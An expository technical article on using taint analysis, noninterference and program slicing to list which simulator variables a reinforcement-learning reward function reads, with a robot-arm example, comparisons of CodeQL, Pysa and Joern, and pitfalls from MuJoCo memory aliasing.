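# Tracing which simulator variables a reward function reads: taint and information-flow analysis

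## Reward code, simulator variables and the idea of information flow

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the policy, to choose actions by trial and error. A reward function scores the outcome of each action with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, which models an environment such as a robot's workshop and stores the environment's state in variables, such as each object's position and speed, which objects are touching, and how many times an event has happened.

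The reward function is often ordinary code that runs alongside the simulator and has access to all of the simulator's variables. Information-flow analysis is a family of methods for finding out which of a program's inputs can influence which of its outputs. Computer-security researchers developed its foundations in the 1970s to find out whether programs on shared computers leaked secret data. Taint analysis marks a value and follows the mark through the program. Applying these methods to a reward function gives its read set, the list of simulator variables on which the reward's value can depend. The list matters because the learning algorithm works on the reward as coded, so training can exploit a variable that the code depends on even if the designer has forgotten about it.

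### The training loop and what the reward code can reach

One step of training runs as follows. The simulator holds a state s, which is the collection of all its variables. An observation function O picks out of s what the policy may know, for instance a camera image. The policy π chooses an action from that observation. The simulator works out the next state s′, and the reward function R computes a number from it:

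o = O(s), a = π(o), s′ = T(s, a), r = R(s′)

Here T is the simulator's rule for getting from one state to the next. Both O and R take the whole state as input. O discards most of it on purpose, because a real robot will have only its sensors. R has no such limit, and the two functions need not use the same variables.

A Python reward function typically takes one argument, the simulator object, and can read any of that object's attributes. A leading underscore in an attribute's name marks it as private by convention, but Python does not block the read. The function can also follow references from the simulator to other objects, call helper functions that read other variables, or look up global variables. The signature `def reward(sim):` therefore doesn't show which of several thousand variables the function uses.

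An auditor checks the read set for three things in particular. Privileged state is simulator state that the reward or the trainer can read but the policy cannot observe. An agent-writable variable is one that the policy's actions can change by a route the designer did not intend to reward. A counter records how often an event has happened, and the policy may be able to inflate it by repeating the event.

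### A robot arm, a block and a bin

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to move a block into a bin. The policy receives a camera image and the arm's joint angles. The reward function is this:

```python
def reward(sim):
    if not sim.contact_flag:
        return 0.0
    r = 1.0 - distance(sim.block_pos, sim.marker_pos)  # metres
    if sim.deliveries > sim.last_deliveries:
        r = r + 10.0
    sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries
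    return r
```

The variable `contact_flag` is true while the gripper touches the block. `block_pos` and `marker_pos` hold the coordinates of the block and of a marker that the designer placed at the bin as a target for the distance term. The marker is an ordinary simulated object, so the arm can move it. `deliveries` goes up each time the block enters the bin, and `last_deliveries` holds the count from the last time the function ran to completion.

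When the gripper holds the block 0.2 metres from the marker and there is no new delivery, the reward is 0.8. If `deliveries` has just gone up, the reward is 10.8. A delivery adds as much reward as ten steps of holding the block exactly at the marker.

If the gripper releases the block before it lands, `contact_flag` is false when `deliveries` goes up. The function then returns 0 without updating `last_deliveries`, so it awards the ten points only when the gripper next touches the block.

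### Sources, sinks, labels and two kinds of flow

A source is a place where a tracked value enters the program. In the example, the sources are the five simulator variables at the start of the call to `reward`. A sink is a place where the analyst checks what has arrived. Here, the sink is the number that `reward` returns through either of its two `return` statements. A label, or taint, is a mark on a value that records which sources have influenced it.

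The algebra of labels goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She assigned every storage object, which can be as small as a single program variable, to a security class, and defined an operation for combining classes. When a program computes a result from two values, the class of the result is the combination of their classes. In one of her examples, the classes are sets of properties. A system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a value computed from a medical and a financial record belongs to the class {medical, financial}. That value may go only to places whose class includes both properties. For a reward function, each simulator variable can serve as a property. A label is then a set of variable names, labels combine by union, and the value that the distance line puts into `r` has the label {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`}. Five variables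 allow 2⁵ = 32 different labels.

The union includes both operands' labels even when one operand has little effect on the result. Denning argued for this on grounds of consistency. Adding b to a when b is zero is the same as copying a, so a rule that lets the sum flow somewhere should also let a flow there. The drawback is that a label doesn't show how much each operand affects the result. If the designer multiplied the distance by a thousandth, the label on `r` would be the same.

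An explicit flow is influence through assignment or arithmetic. The code passes `block_pos` and `marker_pos` to `distance`, subtracts the result from 1 and returns the difference, so both variables flow explicitly into the reward. An audit that looked only for explicit flows would find only those two variables.

The other three variables affect the reward through branches, which makes their influence an implicit flow. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrated this with a program that sets y to 1 and then, if x is 0, sets y to 0. When x can only be 0 or 1, y always ends up equal to x, although no statement copies x into y. The contact check in the reward function works the same way. The constant 0.0 isn't computed from any variable, yet anyone who receives exactly 0.0 can infer that the gripper was not touching the block (or, by a rare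 coincidence, that the block lay exactly one metre from the marker). `contact_flag` therefore belongs in the read set. So do `deliveries` and `last_deliveries`, because comparing them determines whether the code adds the constant 10.0.

In Denning's account, an implicit flow passes information from the tested variable whether or not the program executes the statement that depends on it. On an ordinary step, the missing bonus shows that no new delivery has come in, just as a bonus would show that one had. This is a problem for any tool that monitors only the statements a program executes, and tools differ a good deal in how they handle branches.

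The remaining line, `sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries`, creates an explicit flow into the simulator, not into the returned number. The comparison reads the stored value on the next call, so a delivery count from one step affects the reward of a later one. Denning and Denning treat flow as transitive, so if x flows to y and y flows to z, then x flows indirectly to z. Such chains also extend back from the reward function into the simulator. The simulator computes `contact_flag` from the shapes and positions of the gripper and block, so the gripper's position influences the reward although it doesn't appear in the reward code. The read set has five members because tracking starts with the values stored at the moment of the call. Starting further back, inside the physics code, would produce a longer list.

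Bookkeeping variables should be labeled just as the obvious data are. Denning and Denning describe a process that leaks a secret number x by locking x files, so an observer can learn x by counting the locked files without opening any. Their remedy was to give every state variable its own security class. In a simulator, the locked files correspond to the step counts, flags and caches that designers tend not to think of as part of the scene.

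### When a reward does not depend on a variable

"Depends on" needs an exact meaning before anyone can say whether a list of reads is complete. The property that supplies it is noninterference. The reward does not depend on a variable x if any two states that differ only in x give the same reward:

for all states s and s′: if s and s′ agree on every variable except x, then R(s) = R(s′)

Two states that differ only in x but have different rewards are enough to show that the reward depends on x. The table starts from the state described earlier, where the gripper is touching the block, the block is 0.2 metres from the marker, both delivery counts are 3, and the reward is 0.8.

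| Variable changed | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| `contact_flag` | true to false | 0 |
| `block_pos` | 0.3 m further from the marker | 0.5 |
| `marker_pos` | 0.3 m further from the block | 0.5 |
| `deliveries` | 3 to 4 | 10.8 |
| `last_deliveries` | 3 to 2 | 10.8 |
| colour of the bin | red to blue | 0.8 |

The first five rows prove that the reward depends on their variables. The last row doesn't prove that the reward is independent of colour, because independence must hold for all pairs of states and the row covers only one. Reading the code shows that colour is irrelevant. The test results also depend on the starting state. If `contact_flag` starts out false, the reward stays at 0 however the other four variables are changed.

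The definition covers all combinations of values, including those the simulator would never produce, because restricting it to states that really occur could miss dependencies. Suppose the simulator keeps a second copy of the block's position and updates both copies together. No two states that occur would then differ in `block_pos` alone, so there would be no counterexample and the condition would hold. The same would be true of the copy. Under the restricted definition, the reward would depend on neither variable, even though it changes with the block's position.

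The word noninterference comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, who stated it rather differently. They modelled a computer system as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands w, and strike out every command that came from a group of users G. If another user u gets the same output from the shortened sequence as from the full one, whatever w was, then G does not interfere with u:

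output(w, u) = output(w without G's commands, u)

A narrower version removes only certain commands issued by G. This form covers whole histories, so it would catch an influence that passes through `last_deliveries` from one step to the next, whereas comparing two states for a single call treats that influence as separate reads. But it fits a robot less well, because no single command means "push the marker". The policy sends motor signals, and the marker moves if the arm happens to be in the way.

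*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of work, gives the two-state form of the definition. It divides a program's variables into high (confidential) and low (public), and counts the program as secure if any two starting states with the same low values lead to behaviour that an attacker cannot tell apart. It traces the idea to Cohen's earlier work on strong dependency. The definition for rewards follows if x is the only high variable and the returned number is the only thing the attacker can observe.

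No procedure can decide this property for every program. Denning and Denning showed this with the statement "if f(x) halts, set y to 0". A procedure that could always tell whether information flows from x to y would also solve the halting problem, because it could tell whether an arbitrary computation f(x) ever finishes. They therefore asked an easier question, whether the program's text specifies a flow, even if no run could produce it. In one of their examples, a statement tests whether x is zero and, inside that test, copies z into y only if x is not zero. Their method reports a flow from z to y, although the copy can never happen. It would also report a flow from a hidden variable to the reward if the reward function used that variable only in a branch that can never run.

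Goguen and Meseguer objected that information-flow techniques in general make analysts examine many cases that cannot occur, because the analysts start from what could potentially flow and chain the flows together. They proposed first stating who must not interfere with whom, then verifying it. Both approaches are useful for reward functions. A designer who already suspects that the reward depends on the marker can write down "the reward must not depend on `marker_pos`" and test exactly that. If the designer does not yet know what the code reads, they first need the list of possible dependencies, even if some of them cannot occur.

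### Confidentiality and integrity

Security researchers use the same techniques to protect confidentiality, by keeping secret data from reaching the wrong destination, and integrity, by keeping untrusted data from reaching places where the program relies on it. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality and that controlling flows can enforce both.

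Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) came out of a project to build a secure computer for the US Air Force. Military secrecy rules governed who could read data but barely covered who could change it. The report's example is a database of interstate transport routes. There is little reason to keep it secret, and many harmless programs read it. But logistics programs depend on its being correct in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single security level cannot express "everyone may read, almost no one may write", so the report gave every object a second level, for integrity.

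The two sets of rules then run in opposite directions:

| | A program may read an object if | A program may change an object if |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | the object's secrecy level is no higher than the program's | the object's secrecy level is no lower than the program's |
| Strict integrity | the object's integrity level is no lower than the program's | the object's integrity level is no higher than the program's |

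The strict integrity rule, which forbids a trusted program from reading untrusted data, is too restrictive for a reward function. The policy is the untrusted party, so the rule would exclude `marker_pos`, which the arm can shift, but also `block_pos`, even though the task is to move the block. A reward that depended on nothing the policy could affect would be useless for training. An integrity analysis of a reward therefore has to establish which actions let the policy change each variable, and whether the designer meant to reward those actions.

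MITRE's report also contains looser policies, of which the "ring" policy is closer to what a reward designer needs. It allows a program to read anything but makes the program responsible for checking doubtful data. For example, a reward function could still read `marker_pos` if it first checked that the marker was still beside the bin.

Neither kind of rule guarantees a good reward. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, by computing something wrongly. If the designer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus in the distance line, the read set would be the same five variables, but the arm would learn to carry the block away from the bin.

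Privileged state raises the confidentiality question. All five variables in the example are privileged in the strict sense, because the policy receives only pixels and joint angles. The camera image shows roughly where the block and the marker are, but reveals much less about how many deliveries the simulator has counted. The reward passes some of this hidden information to the learning algorithm, where it can shape the policy. Designers often do this deliberately, so deciding whether a given read of hidden state is a fault requires a separate judgement.

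Agent-writable variables raise the integrity question, and `marker_pos` is an obvious example. The arm can push the marker to the block while keeping the gripper against the block. The distance then falls to almost zero and the reward is close to 1 on every step, although the bin is still empty. The problem with `contact_flag` is less obvious. When the block is more than a metre from the marker, the distance term is negative, so a policy can raise its reward to 0 by letting go of the block, which is surely not why the designer added the contact check.

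Counters are also mainly an integrity concern, though a slightly different one. The designer meant to reward `deliveries`, and putting the block in the bin is the right way to raise it. But the designer probably did not intend the arm to take the block out and drop it in again for another ten points each time. The reward's label doesn't reveal this because it is the same after one delivery as after a hundred. The auditor has to check separately whether anything in the simulator stops the count from going up.

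## Listing a reward's reads from its source code

If a designer writes the reward as data instead of code, an auditor can read the list of variables straight off the file. Gym Retro's *Game Integration*, the manual of a toolkit that turns old console games into training environments, describes two small files that work this way. `data.json` gives each variable a name, a memory address and a number format. `scenario.json` names the variables that count towards the reward and the variables that end the game (the "done condition"). For the game Airstriker, `data.json` defines `score`, `lives` and `gameover`, and the reward part of `scenario.json` is this:

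```json
"reward": {
  "variables": {
    "score": { "reward": 1.0 }
  }
}
```

By default the toolkit takes the change in each listed variable since the previous step, multiplies it by that variable's coefficient, and adds up the results. The Airstriker reward therefore reads the current and previous scores. `lives` and `gameover` appear only in the done condition, so they can't change the reward for a given step, but they affect how many more steps the policy has in which to score.

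However, the format can express very little. Each variable contributes its own term to a sum, after at most one simple operation, such as taking its sign or comparing it with a fixed number. The robot arm's delivery bonus would fit, as `deliveries` with a coefficient of 10. The distance between the block and the marker would not, because no operation combines two variables. The contact check would not fit either, because one variable cannot switch off another's term. Even some game scores are hard to handle, because a few games update the digits over several frames. For these, Gym Retro's guidance is to correct the reward with a script in the Lua programming language, so the auditor has to read code again.

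The files also leave out how the game computes the variable and whether a player can increase it without making progress. They may also describe the wrong piece of memory. Designers find addresses by searching the game's memory while they play, and the Gym Retro manual warns that they often find a copy of the variable they want. A high-score variable, for instance, can hold the same value as the score for a long time. A wrong number format is harder to notice. If the score takes up two bytes and the designer declares four, the reward also reads the two adjacent bytes, and the mistake may only show up in a later level, when those bytes change and the score suddenly jumps. The manual recommends overwriting the value in memory, continuing to play, and checking whether the score on the screen changes to match. *Game Integration*, the manual for Gym Retro's successor, Stable Retro, documents the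 same files and repeats the same warnings.

### Following labels through ordinary code

Most rewards for simulated robots are programs, so the auditor has to work out the reads from the statements. A static analysis does this without running anything. It computes a label for every variable at every point in the program, as follows:

1. Build a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow from each statement to any statement that could run next.
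2. Give each simulator field a label containing its own name. Constants get the empty label, ∅.
3. For each assignment x = f(y, z), set L(x) = L(y) ∪ L(z), where L(x) means the label of x. This replaces whatever label x had before.
4. Where two paths through the graph meet, give each variable the union of its labels on the two paths.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no label changes.

The table applies these rules to the robot arm's reward function.

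| Statement | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| `if not sim.contact_flag:` | none, because it assigns nothing |
| `return 0.0` | this returned value has the label ∅ |
| `r = 1.0 - distance(sim.block_pos, sim.marker_pos)` | L(r) = ∅ ∪ {`block_pos`} ∪ {`marker_pos`} |
| `if sim.deliveries > sim.last_deliveries:` | none |
| `r = r + 10.0` | L(r) = {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} ∪ ∅ |
| the paths with and without the bonus meet | the union of two identical labels, so no change |
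| `sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries` | L(last_deliveries) = {`deliveries`} |
| `return r` | this returned value has the label {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} |

The union over the two `return` statements is {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`}, two of the five variables in the read set. The other three affect the reward only through branches, so finding them requires an additional rule for control dependence.

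This function has no loop, so a single pass settles every label. Loops are the reason for step 5. Here is a fragment that rewards the gripper's speed two readings before the latest:

```python
r = previous = newest = 0.0
for reading in sim.gripper_speeds:
    r = previous
    previous = newest
    newest = reading
```

On the first pass through the loop body, `previous` is still a constant when the code copies it into `r`, so `r` gets an empty label. An analysis that stopped there would conclude that the reward reads nothing. The simulator's label moves along by one variable per pass:

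| After pass | L(newest) | L(previous) | L(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {`gripper_speeds`} | ∅ | ∅ |
| 2 | {`gripper_speeds`} | {`gripper_speeds`} | ∅ |
| 3 | {`gripper_speeds`} | {`gripper_speeds`} | {`gripper_speeds`} |
| 4 | no change | no change | no change |

The fourth pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops at a fixed point, a result that further passes would not change. The analysis always reaches one because a pass can add names to the label at a given point in the program but never remove them, and the number of names is finite. With three variables and five simulator fields, for example, the labels at any one point can grow at most fifteen times.

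Training is also a loop, since the learning algorithm calls the reward function at every step. The analyst can model this by adding an arrow from the function's `return` statements back to its first line. `last_deliveries` then starts the next call with the label {`last_deliveries`, `deliveries`}, which records that the variable may still hold a count from an earlier step.

### Summaries of called functions

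The line that computes the distance calls the function `distance`, and the table assumed that both of the function's arguments affect the result. In a large program, reanalysing the body of `distance` at every call would waste a lot of work, so most tools analyse each function once and store a short summary of how it affects labels.

Pyre's *Implementation Details* describes how this works in Pysa, Facebook's taint analyser for Python, built on its type checker, Pyre. A Pysa summary records which arguments reach a sink inside the function, which sources the function returns, and which arguments pass their taint to the returned value. For `distance(a, b)`, the summary records that both `a` and `b` pass their labels to the result. If a helper function `bin_distance(sim)` looked up the two positions itself, its summary would instead list `block_pos` and `marker_pos` as sources that it returns,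 although the caller passes only `sim`.

A function's summary depends on the summaries of the functions it calls, so Pysa must iterate to a fixed point here as well. If `distance` calls a function `norm` that Pysa hasn't yet summarised, the first summary of `distance` may be incomplete. When the summary of `norm` changes, Pysa reanalyses every function that calls it, and it stops only when a full round changes no summaries. This also handles recursive functions.

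### Program slicing

Programmers have long used a closely related technique, backward program slicing, for debugging. When a variable has the wrong value at some line, a backward slice is the part of the code that could have caused it. *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) credits the idea to Mark Weiser and uses the term "slicing criterion" for the starting value. The slicer collects the statements that influence this value, then the statements that influence those, and so on.

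If the criterion is the number that `reward` returns, the slice for a single call contains every statement except `sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries`, which runs too late to affect that number. Over a whole episode, the slice also contains that line, because the next call reads the stored count. The read set is the list of simulator fields that appear in the slice.

Traditional slicing includes the branches. According to *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016), a slice is a runnable program that must reproduce the original's behaviour at the criterion. A slice without the contact check would fail this requirement, because it would return the wrong reward whenever the gripper had let go of the block. A slicer is therefore a better starting point for a reward audit than a taint tool that follows only assignments. A robot's reward may also call a few hundred lines of helper code, and the slice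 shows the auditor which of those lines carry a suspicious variable into the result.

An auditor can also slice forwards, starting from a variable and collecting everything it affects, as *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) explains. This is useful when a designer already suspects one variable. For example, a forward slice from `marker_pos` would show whether the marker's position affects anything other than through the distance term.

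### Why the list cannot be exact

No analysis can return exactly the variables a reward depends on for every possible program. Denning and Denning's halting example shows this, and it is one instance of a broader result that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether the reward depends on `marker_pos`, but not properties of the program's text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

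The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A simulator on a real computer has finitely many states, so an auditor could in principle compare them all. In practice there are too many, since three coordinates stored as 64-bit numbers alone have 2¹⁹² possible settings.

Static analysis gets around the problem as Denning and Denning did, by accepting some false reports. An analysis that never misses a real dependence, as long as its stated assumptions hold, is called sound. Consider this reward:

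```python
r = sim.x - sim.x
```

The rule for assignments gives L(r) = {`x`}, so the analysis reports a read of `x`. The code does read `x`, but the result is 0 for any finite value, so the reward doesn't depend on it. (If an unstable simulation makes `x` infinite, the subtraction gives "not a number", and the report is right.) *Abstract Program Slicing* distinguishes syntactic dependence, where one variable appears in the formula for another, from semantic dependence, where changing one can change the other. Its method checks each syntactic dependence for a semantic one, so it can produce smaller slices. By Rice's theorem, any such refinement will still leave some false reports.

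A list with a few false entries is still useful because it narrows what the auditor has to check. A sound analysis omits only variables that the reward doesn't read, so the auditor can ignore those and test each reported variable by changing it alone. A simulator may have thousands of variables, but checking ten reported ones by hand takes an afternoon.

The list stops being useful when the analysis reports nearly everything, a problem called over-tainting. Simulators are prone to it because they keep so much of their state under a single object. Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)* notes that when an object is tainted, Pysa treats all its attributes as tainted too. An auditor who marked `sim` itself as the source would therefore learn only that the reward depends on the simulator. It is better to mark each field separately, but tools can still lose this detail. Pyre's *Advanced Topics*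 lists several situations in which Pysa taints the whole object instead of individual attributes, which it calls broadening. One is a loop that follows a chain of references of unknown length, such as from a person to their parent, then to the parent's parent. Robot code contains similar loops, such as one that goes from the gripper through the links of the arm to the base. Pysa has to limit the depth it tracks in order to finish. It marks the flows it has broadened, so an auditor can check them last.

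Facebook's engineers report that their tool *Pysa* found 330 distinct issues in proposed code changes in the first half of 2020. They judged 49 to be significant and another 131 real but less severe. The other 150, or 45 percent, were false alarms. The engineers considered this acceptable because they had designed the tool to avoid missing security holes. A reward audit has similar priorities, but its false-alarm rate may differ because Facebook's figure comes from web-server code.

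### Where Python breaks the guarantee

A sound analysis needs to know what each statement could do, and Python allows statements whose meaning depends on data that is available only at run time. The simplest case for a reward function is an attribute with a computed name:

```python
goal = getattr(sim, target + "_pos")
```

If `target` comes from a configuration file, the source code does not determine whether this line reads `block_pos`, `marker_pos` or some other position. A cautious analysis would have to report every field whose name could match, and an analysis that skipped the line would miss a real read. With `eval`, which runs a string as code, the possible reads are not limited to matching names, because the string could contain any expression.

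Method calls can be just as unclear. A training program might call `task.score(sim)`, where `task` could belong to any of twenty classes, each with its own `score` method. A sound analysis combines the labels from all twenty. Pysa does something like this when it knows the base class, assuming that the call could reach any subclass's version. Pyre warns that one method with 106 such versions can cause slow analysis and false alarms. Without type information, the tool may not know which classes to consider, so adding type annotations to the simulator's main classes is an easy way to improve a reward audit.

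Facebook also gives an example in which a program imports a module by passing its name as a string to `importlib.import_module`, then calls a dangerous function from it. Pysa reports nothing because it does not recognise the module. The engineers could have fixed this case, but they point out that a Python program can import code at any time and change what almost any call does, so Pysa will always miss other cases.

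Native libraries are probably the biggest obstacle for simulators. Physics engines usually do their work in C or C++, and an analyser for Python can't see inside them. Pysa falls back on a default for functions like these and assumes that the arguments' taint passes to the returned value. This works for a compiled version of `distance`. It fails if the compiled function writes its answer into an array that the caller supplies, which is a common way to save memory in numerical code:

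```python
physics.read_forces(sim, buffer)
r = -buffer[0]
```

By default, Pysa assumes that functions do not modify their arguments, so the label of `sim` never reaches `buffer`. Pyre's documentation shows the same gap with a function that appends a tainted value to a list. A command-line option can close the gap, but it slows the analysis and produces more false alarms. The option works by inspecting the function's Python code, which a compiled function does not have, so here the auditor has to write a model of the flow from `sim` to `buffer` by hand. A native function with no arguments, such as `physics.gripper_force()`, also needs a hand-written model, because it takes its value from the engine's own memory and has no argument whose label it could pass on.

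Numerical code causes a further difficulty even without native calls, because two array variables may be views of the same memory.

### CodeQL, Pysa and Joern

Three widely used tools can run taint analysis on Python code, and the auditor must specify the sources, the sinks and how libraries behave for each.

CodeQL, from GitHub, lets the auditor query a program as a database. CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* explains that a query defines where tracking begins with a condition called `isSource` and where it ends with one called `isSink`. The auditor also has to choose between two kinds of tracking, which CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* illustrates with `y = x + 1`. Ordinary data-flow tracking follows only unchanged values, so it stops at the addition, whereas taint tracking continues to `y`. A reward needs taint tracking because almost every reward does arithmetic on what it reads.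 Ordinary data-flow tracking would follow the two positions in the example no further than the subtraction from 1.

CodeQL's *Customizing Library Models for Python* describes how to add missing library behaviour as rows in a text file. A row for the function in the NumPy library that computes the length of a vector could look like this:

```yaml
- ["numpy", "Member[linalg].Member[norm]", "Argument[0]", "ReturnValue", "taint"]
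```

It specifies that taint on the first argument passes to the returned value. The file format is still in beta. The format can also declare sources, but only of a kind meant for network data, so an auditor would do better to define simulator fields as sources in the query.

Pysa splits the same information between a configuration file, which lists the names of sources and sinks and the pairs to report, and model files that attach those names to code. For the robot arm, part of a model file might read:

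```python
simulator.Sim.block_pos: TaintSource[BlockPos]
simulator.Sim.marker_pos: TaintSource[MarkerPos]
def trainer.record_reward(value: TaintSink[Reward]): ...
```

Each field gets its own source name, because a shared name would not show which field reached the reward. The sink is the parameter through which an imaginary training program receives the reward value.

Joern is an open-source platform for code analysis. Its model of a library function consists of the function's name and a list of arrows between argument positions, where 0 is the object that owns the method and -1 is the return value. A model of `distance` would include `1->-1` and `2->-1`. Joern treats any flow the model omits as blocked, so the model also needs `1->1` and `2->2`. Without them, Joern will treat both arguments as clean after the call.

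When Joern has no model of a function, it assumes that taint spreads much more widely than Pysa does. In an example from Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics*, a program calls `x = foo.bar(a, b)`, where only `a` is tainted and `bar` is unknown. Joern taints `x`, `foo` and `b`. This would catch the force reading that a native function writes into a buffer, but it would also add many reads that don't exist.

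| | CodeQL | Pysa | Joern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the auditor declares sources and sinks | conditions in a query | configuration file and model files | sets passed to a query |
| Form of a library model | row in a YAML file | Python signature with annotations | arrows between argument positions |
| Library function with no source code and no model | cannot compute the flow | arguments taint the result | arguments taint the result and one another |

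*Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of Joern's tracker. Joern first builds a graph for each function, with an arrow from every place where a variable receives a value to every place where the code may use that value. It treats all called functions as unknown while building the graph, so the graph contains too many arrows. Joern then searches backwards from the sink and discards arrows that contradict the library models. Because only the search uses these models, an auditor can correct one and search again without rebuilding the graph.

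In the robot example, the search would start at `return r` and go back to both the bonus line and the distance line, since the bonus line may not run. The distance line uses the result of a call, so Joern would create a new task that starts at the `return` statement of `distance` and works back to its two parameters. Another task would connect these parameters to `sim.block_pos` and `sim.marker_pos`. Each task stays inside one function, so Joern can run many at once and reuse their results. The search follows at most five levels of calls, and beyond that Joern assumes everything may affect everything.

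Baker Effendi and colleagues compared Joern with CodeQL and with Semgrep, another static analyser, on small test programs in three languages. The Python set contains 40 cases in which tainted data really reaches the sink and 34 in which it does not. These are the results without the source code of the libraries:

| Tool | Real flows found, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 34 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
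| Joern | 29 | 12 | 0.9 s |
| CodeQL | 23 | 5 | 45 s |
| Semgrep | 15 | 10 | 15 s |

Even the best tool missed more than a quarter of the real flows in programs written specifically to test such tools. This figure matters most for a reward audit, because the reward may still read a variable that any one of these tools doesn't list. In theory, the analysis can be sound, but working tools sacrifice some soundness for speed and because of Python's dynamic features. Joern, for instance, does not track aliases.

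Hand-written library models were of limited help. They cut Joern's false alarms from 36 to 17 in Java but changed none of the counts in Python. Giving Joern the libraries' source code didn't help much either. With it, Joern found 27 real flows instead of 29, raised 11 false alarms, and took 22 seconds.

The ranking should be treated with caution. The researchers were Joern contributors and completed the Python test set themselves from someone else's unfinished version. They also chose the limit of five call levels partly based on scores on the same tests. The comparison used the 2024 versions of CodeQL and Semgrep and did not include Pysa. The most important limitation is that the tests resemble web-security bugs and contain none of the array arithmetic common in a robot's reward code. If missed reads are the main worry, it seems sensible to run more than one tool and investigate everything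 that any of them reports.

### Reward code written by language models

Researchers now often have a language model write the reward function, which makes it more likely that nobody has looked closely at which variables the code reads. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 do pay attention to the variables, mostly to get code that runs.

*Text2Touch* (2025) uses language models to write reward functions that train a robot hand to manipulate objects by touch. Its simulator has over 70 variables, and the models kept producing syntax errors and mismatched types. The paper reports far fewer failures after an example function signature listing every available observation was added to the prompt. This also helps with auditing, because if a reward function receives its inputs as separate named parameters instead of through one large `sim` object, the signature sets an upper limit on what it can read,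 provided that the code doesn't use global variables. With over 70 parameters the limit is loose, but an auditor can tighten it by deleting the parameters that the code never uses.

*MLREF* (2026) has the model list the relevant state variables, with their types and shapes, before it writes any reward code. The prompt restricts the list to variables that the environment's class defines with the prefix `self.`, and warns against the names of function inputs, which may be aliases that the reward code can't access. It also instructs the model to list as many variables as possible. The model then chooses from this list when it writes the reward, so the auditor still has to find out which variables the finished reward uses.

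A narrower interface makes that job easier. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the generated function receives details of the latest step, a dictionary for storing values between steps, and an information dictionary with five fields, including the agent's position, what it is carrying and the step count. Some of the study's prompts also come with static checks for faults such as reward accumulation and misuse of the interface. One of the five fields is a text description of what has just happened. Listing only that field's name would leave out much of what the reward may depend on, since the environment can put almost any part of its state into the text. Gym Retro's `score` has the same problem.

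Tests on a reward function's output alone can't detect that it reads the wrong variable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses one model to match positions in the state vector to their names, then checks that the generated function runs and returns a value of the right type and shape. A function that read the fourth entry of the vector instead of the fifth would pass both checks.

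*Octax* (2025), a collection of arcade games for reinforcement learning, includes a test that comes closer to the question of what the reward should read. The researchers gave gpt-4o-mini a game's machine-level code without documentation and asked it to identify which of 16 registers held the score and which showed that the game was over, justifying each choice from the code. They compared its answers with their own, but cautioned that a different register might also be valid. In Gym Retro, a person has to find these variables by searching through memory.

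None of these projects computes the read set of the finished reward. A literature search also found no study that runs a taint-analysis or slicing tool on a physics simulator's reward function, but the search was too brief to rule one out.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), the closest related work, applies 29 static checks to generated controllers, rather than rewards, before they run. The checks flag imports, `eval` and `exec`, file access, Python's double-underscore attributes and the use of global state, among other things. In one series of programs, they caught a controller that kept its memory in a global variable. They also raised some false warnings about nested functions. Several of the flagged constructs cause static taint analysis to miss reads, so a project that rejected them in reward code could put more trust in a taint tool's list of variables.

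## Several names for one piece of simulator memory

The rules for propagating labels assume that each variable has its own memory, so assigning to one does not change the others. Physics simulators often break this assumption. To save time, they let Python code work directly on the simulator's memory, so two variables can be aliases, meaning that they refer to the same memory.

In MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, several Python variables can refer to the same simulator memory. MuJoCo's *Python*, the manual for its Python interface, explains that the interface exposes the engine's raw memory without copying it. The simulator's state is stored in an object usually named `data`, whose array `data.qpos` holds the position of every joint and every freely moving object. If a program saves the slice `data.qpos[3:8]` and then calls `mj_step`, the function that advances the physics,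 the numbers in the saved slice change. Similarly, a program that appends a body's position, `xpos`, to a list at every step ends up with identical entries, because they all refer to the memory that holds the latest position. Calling `.copy()` on the slice or array before saving it prevents both problems.

The problem also occurs with mujoco-py, an earlier Python interface to the same engine. OpenAI's *Autogenerated wrappers* describes how mujoco-py turned the engine's pointer to `qpos` into a NumPy array that used the same memory.

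### A progress reward that is always zero

Suppose the designer of the robot arm wants to reward progress towards the bin, which lies in the positive x direction. The arm's seven joints take up entries 0 to 6 of `qpos`, and entries 7 to 9 hold the block's x, y and z coordinates.

```python
start = data.qpos[7:10]
mujoco.mj_step(model, data, nstep=20)
r = data.qpos[7] - start[0]          # metres moved along x
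```

The second line advances the physics by twenty 2-millisecond time steps. In that time the block moves from x = 0.50 m to x = 0.53 m.

| First line | `start[0]` before the step | `start[0]` after the step | `data.qpos[7]` after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `data.qpos[7:10]` | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| `data.qpos[7:10].copy()` | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Without the copy, the last line subtracts a number from itself, like `sim.x - sim.x`, so the reward doesn't depend on any variable. Python reports no error. If progress is only one of several terms, the total reward still varies from step to step, so the fault is easy to overlook.

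Both versions read only `qpos`, so a list of field names doesn't distinguish them. The analysis also has to record when each value was valid. With the copy, the reward depends on the values of `qpos[7]` before and after the step. Without the copy, both operands hold the post-step value.

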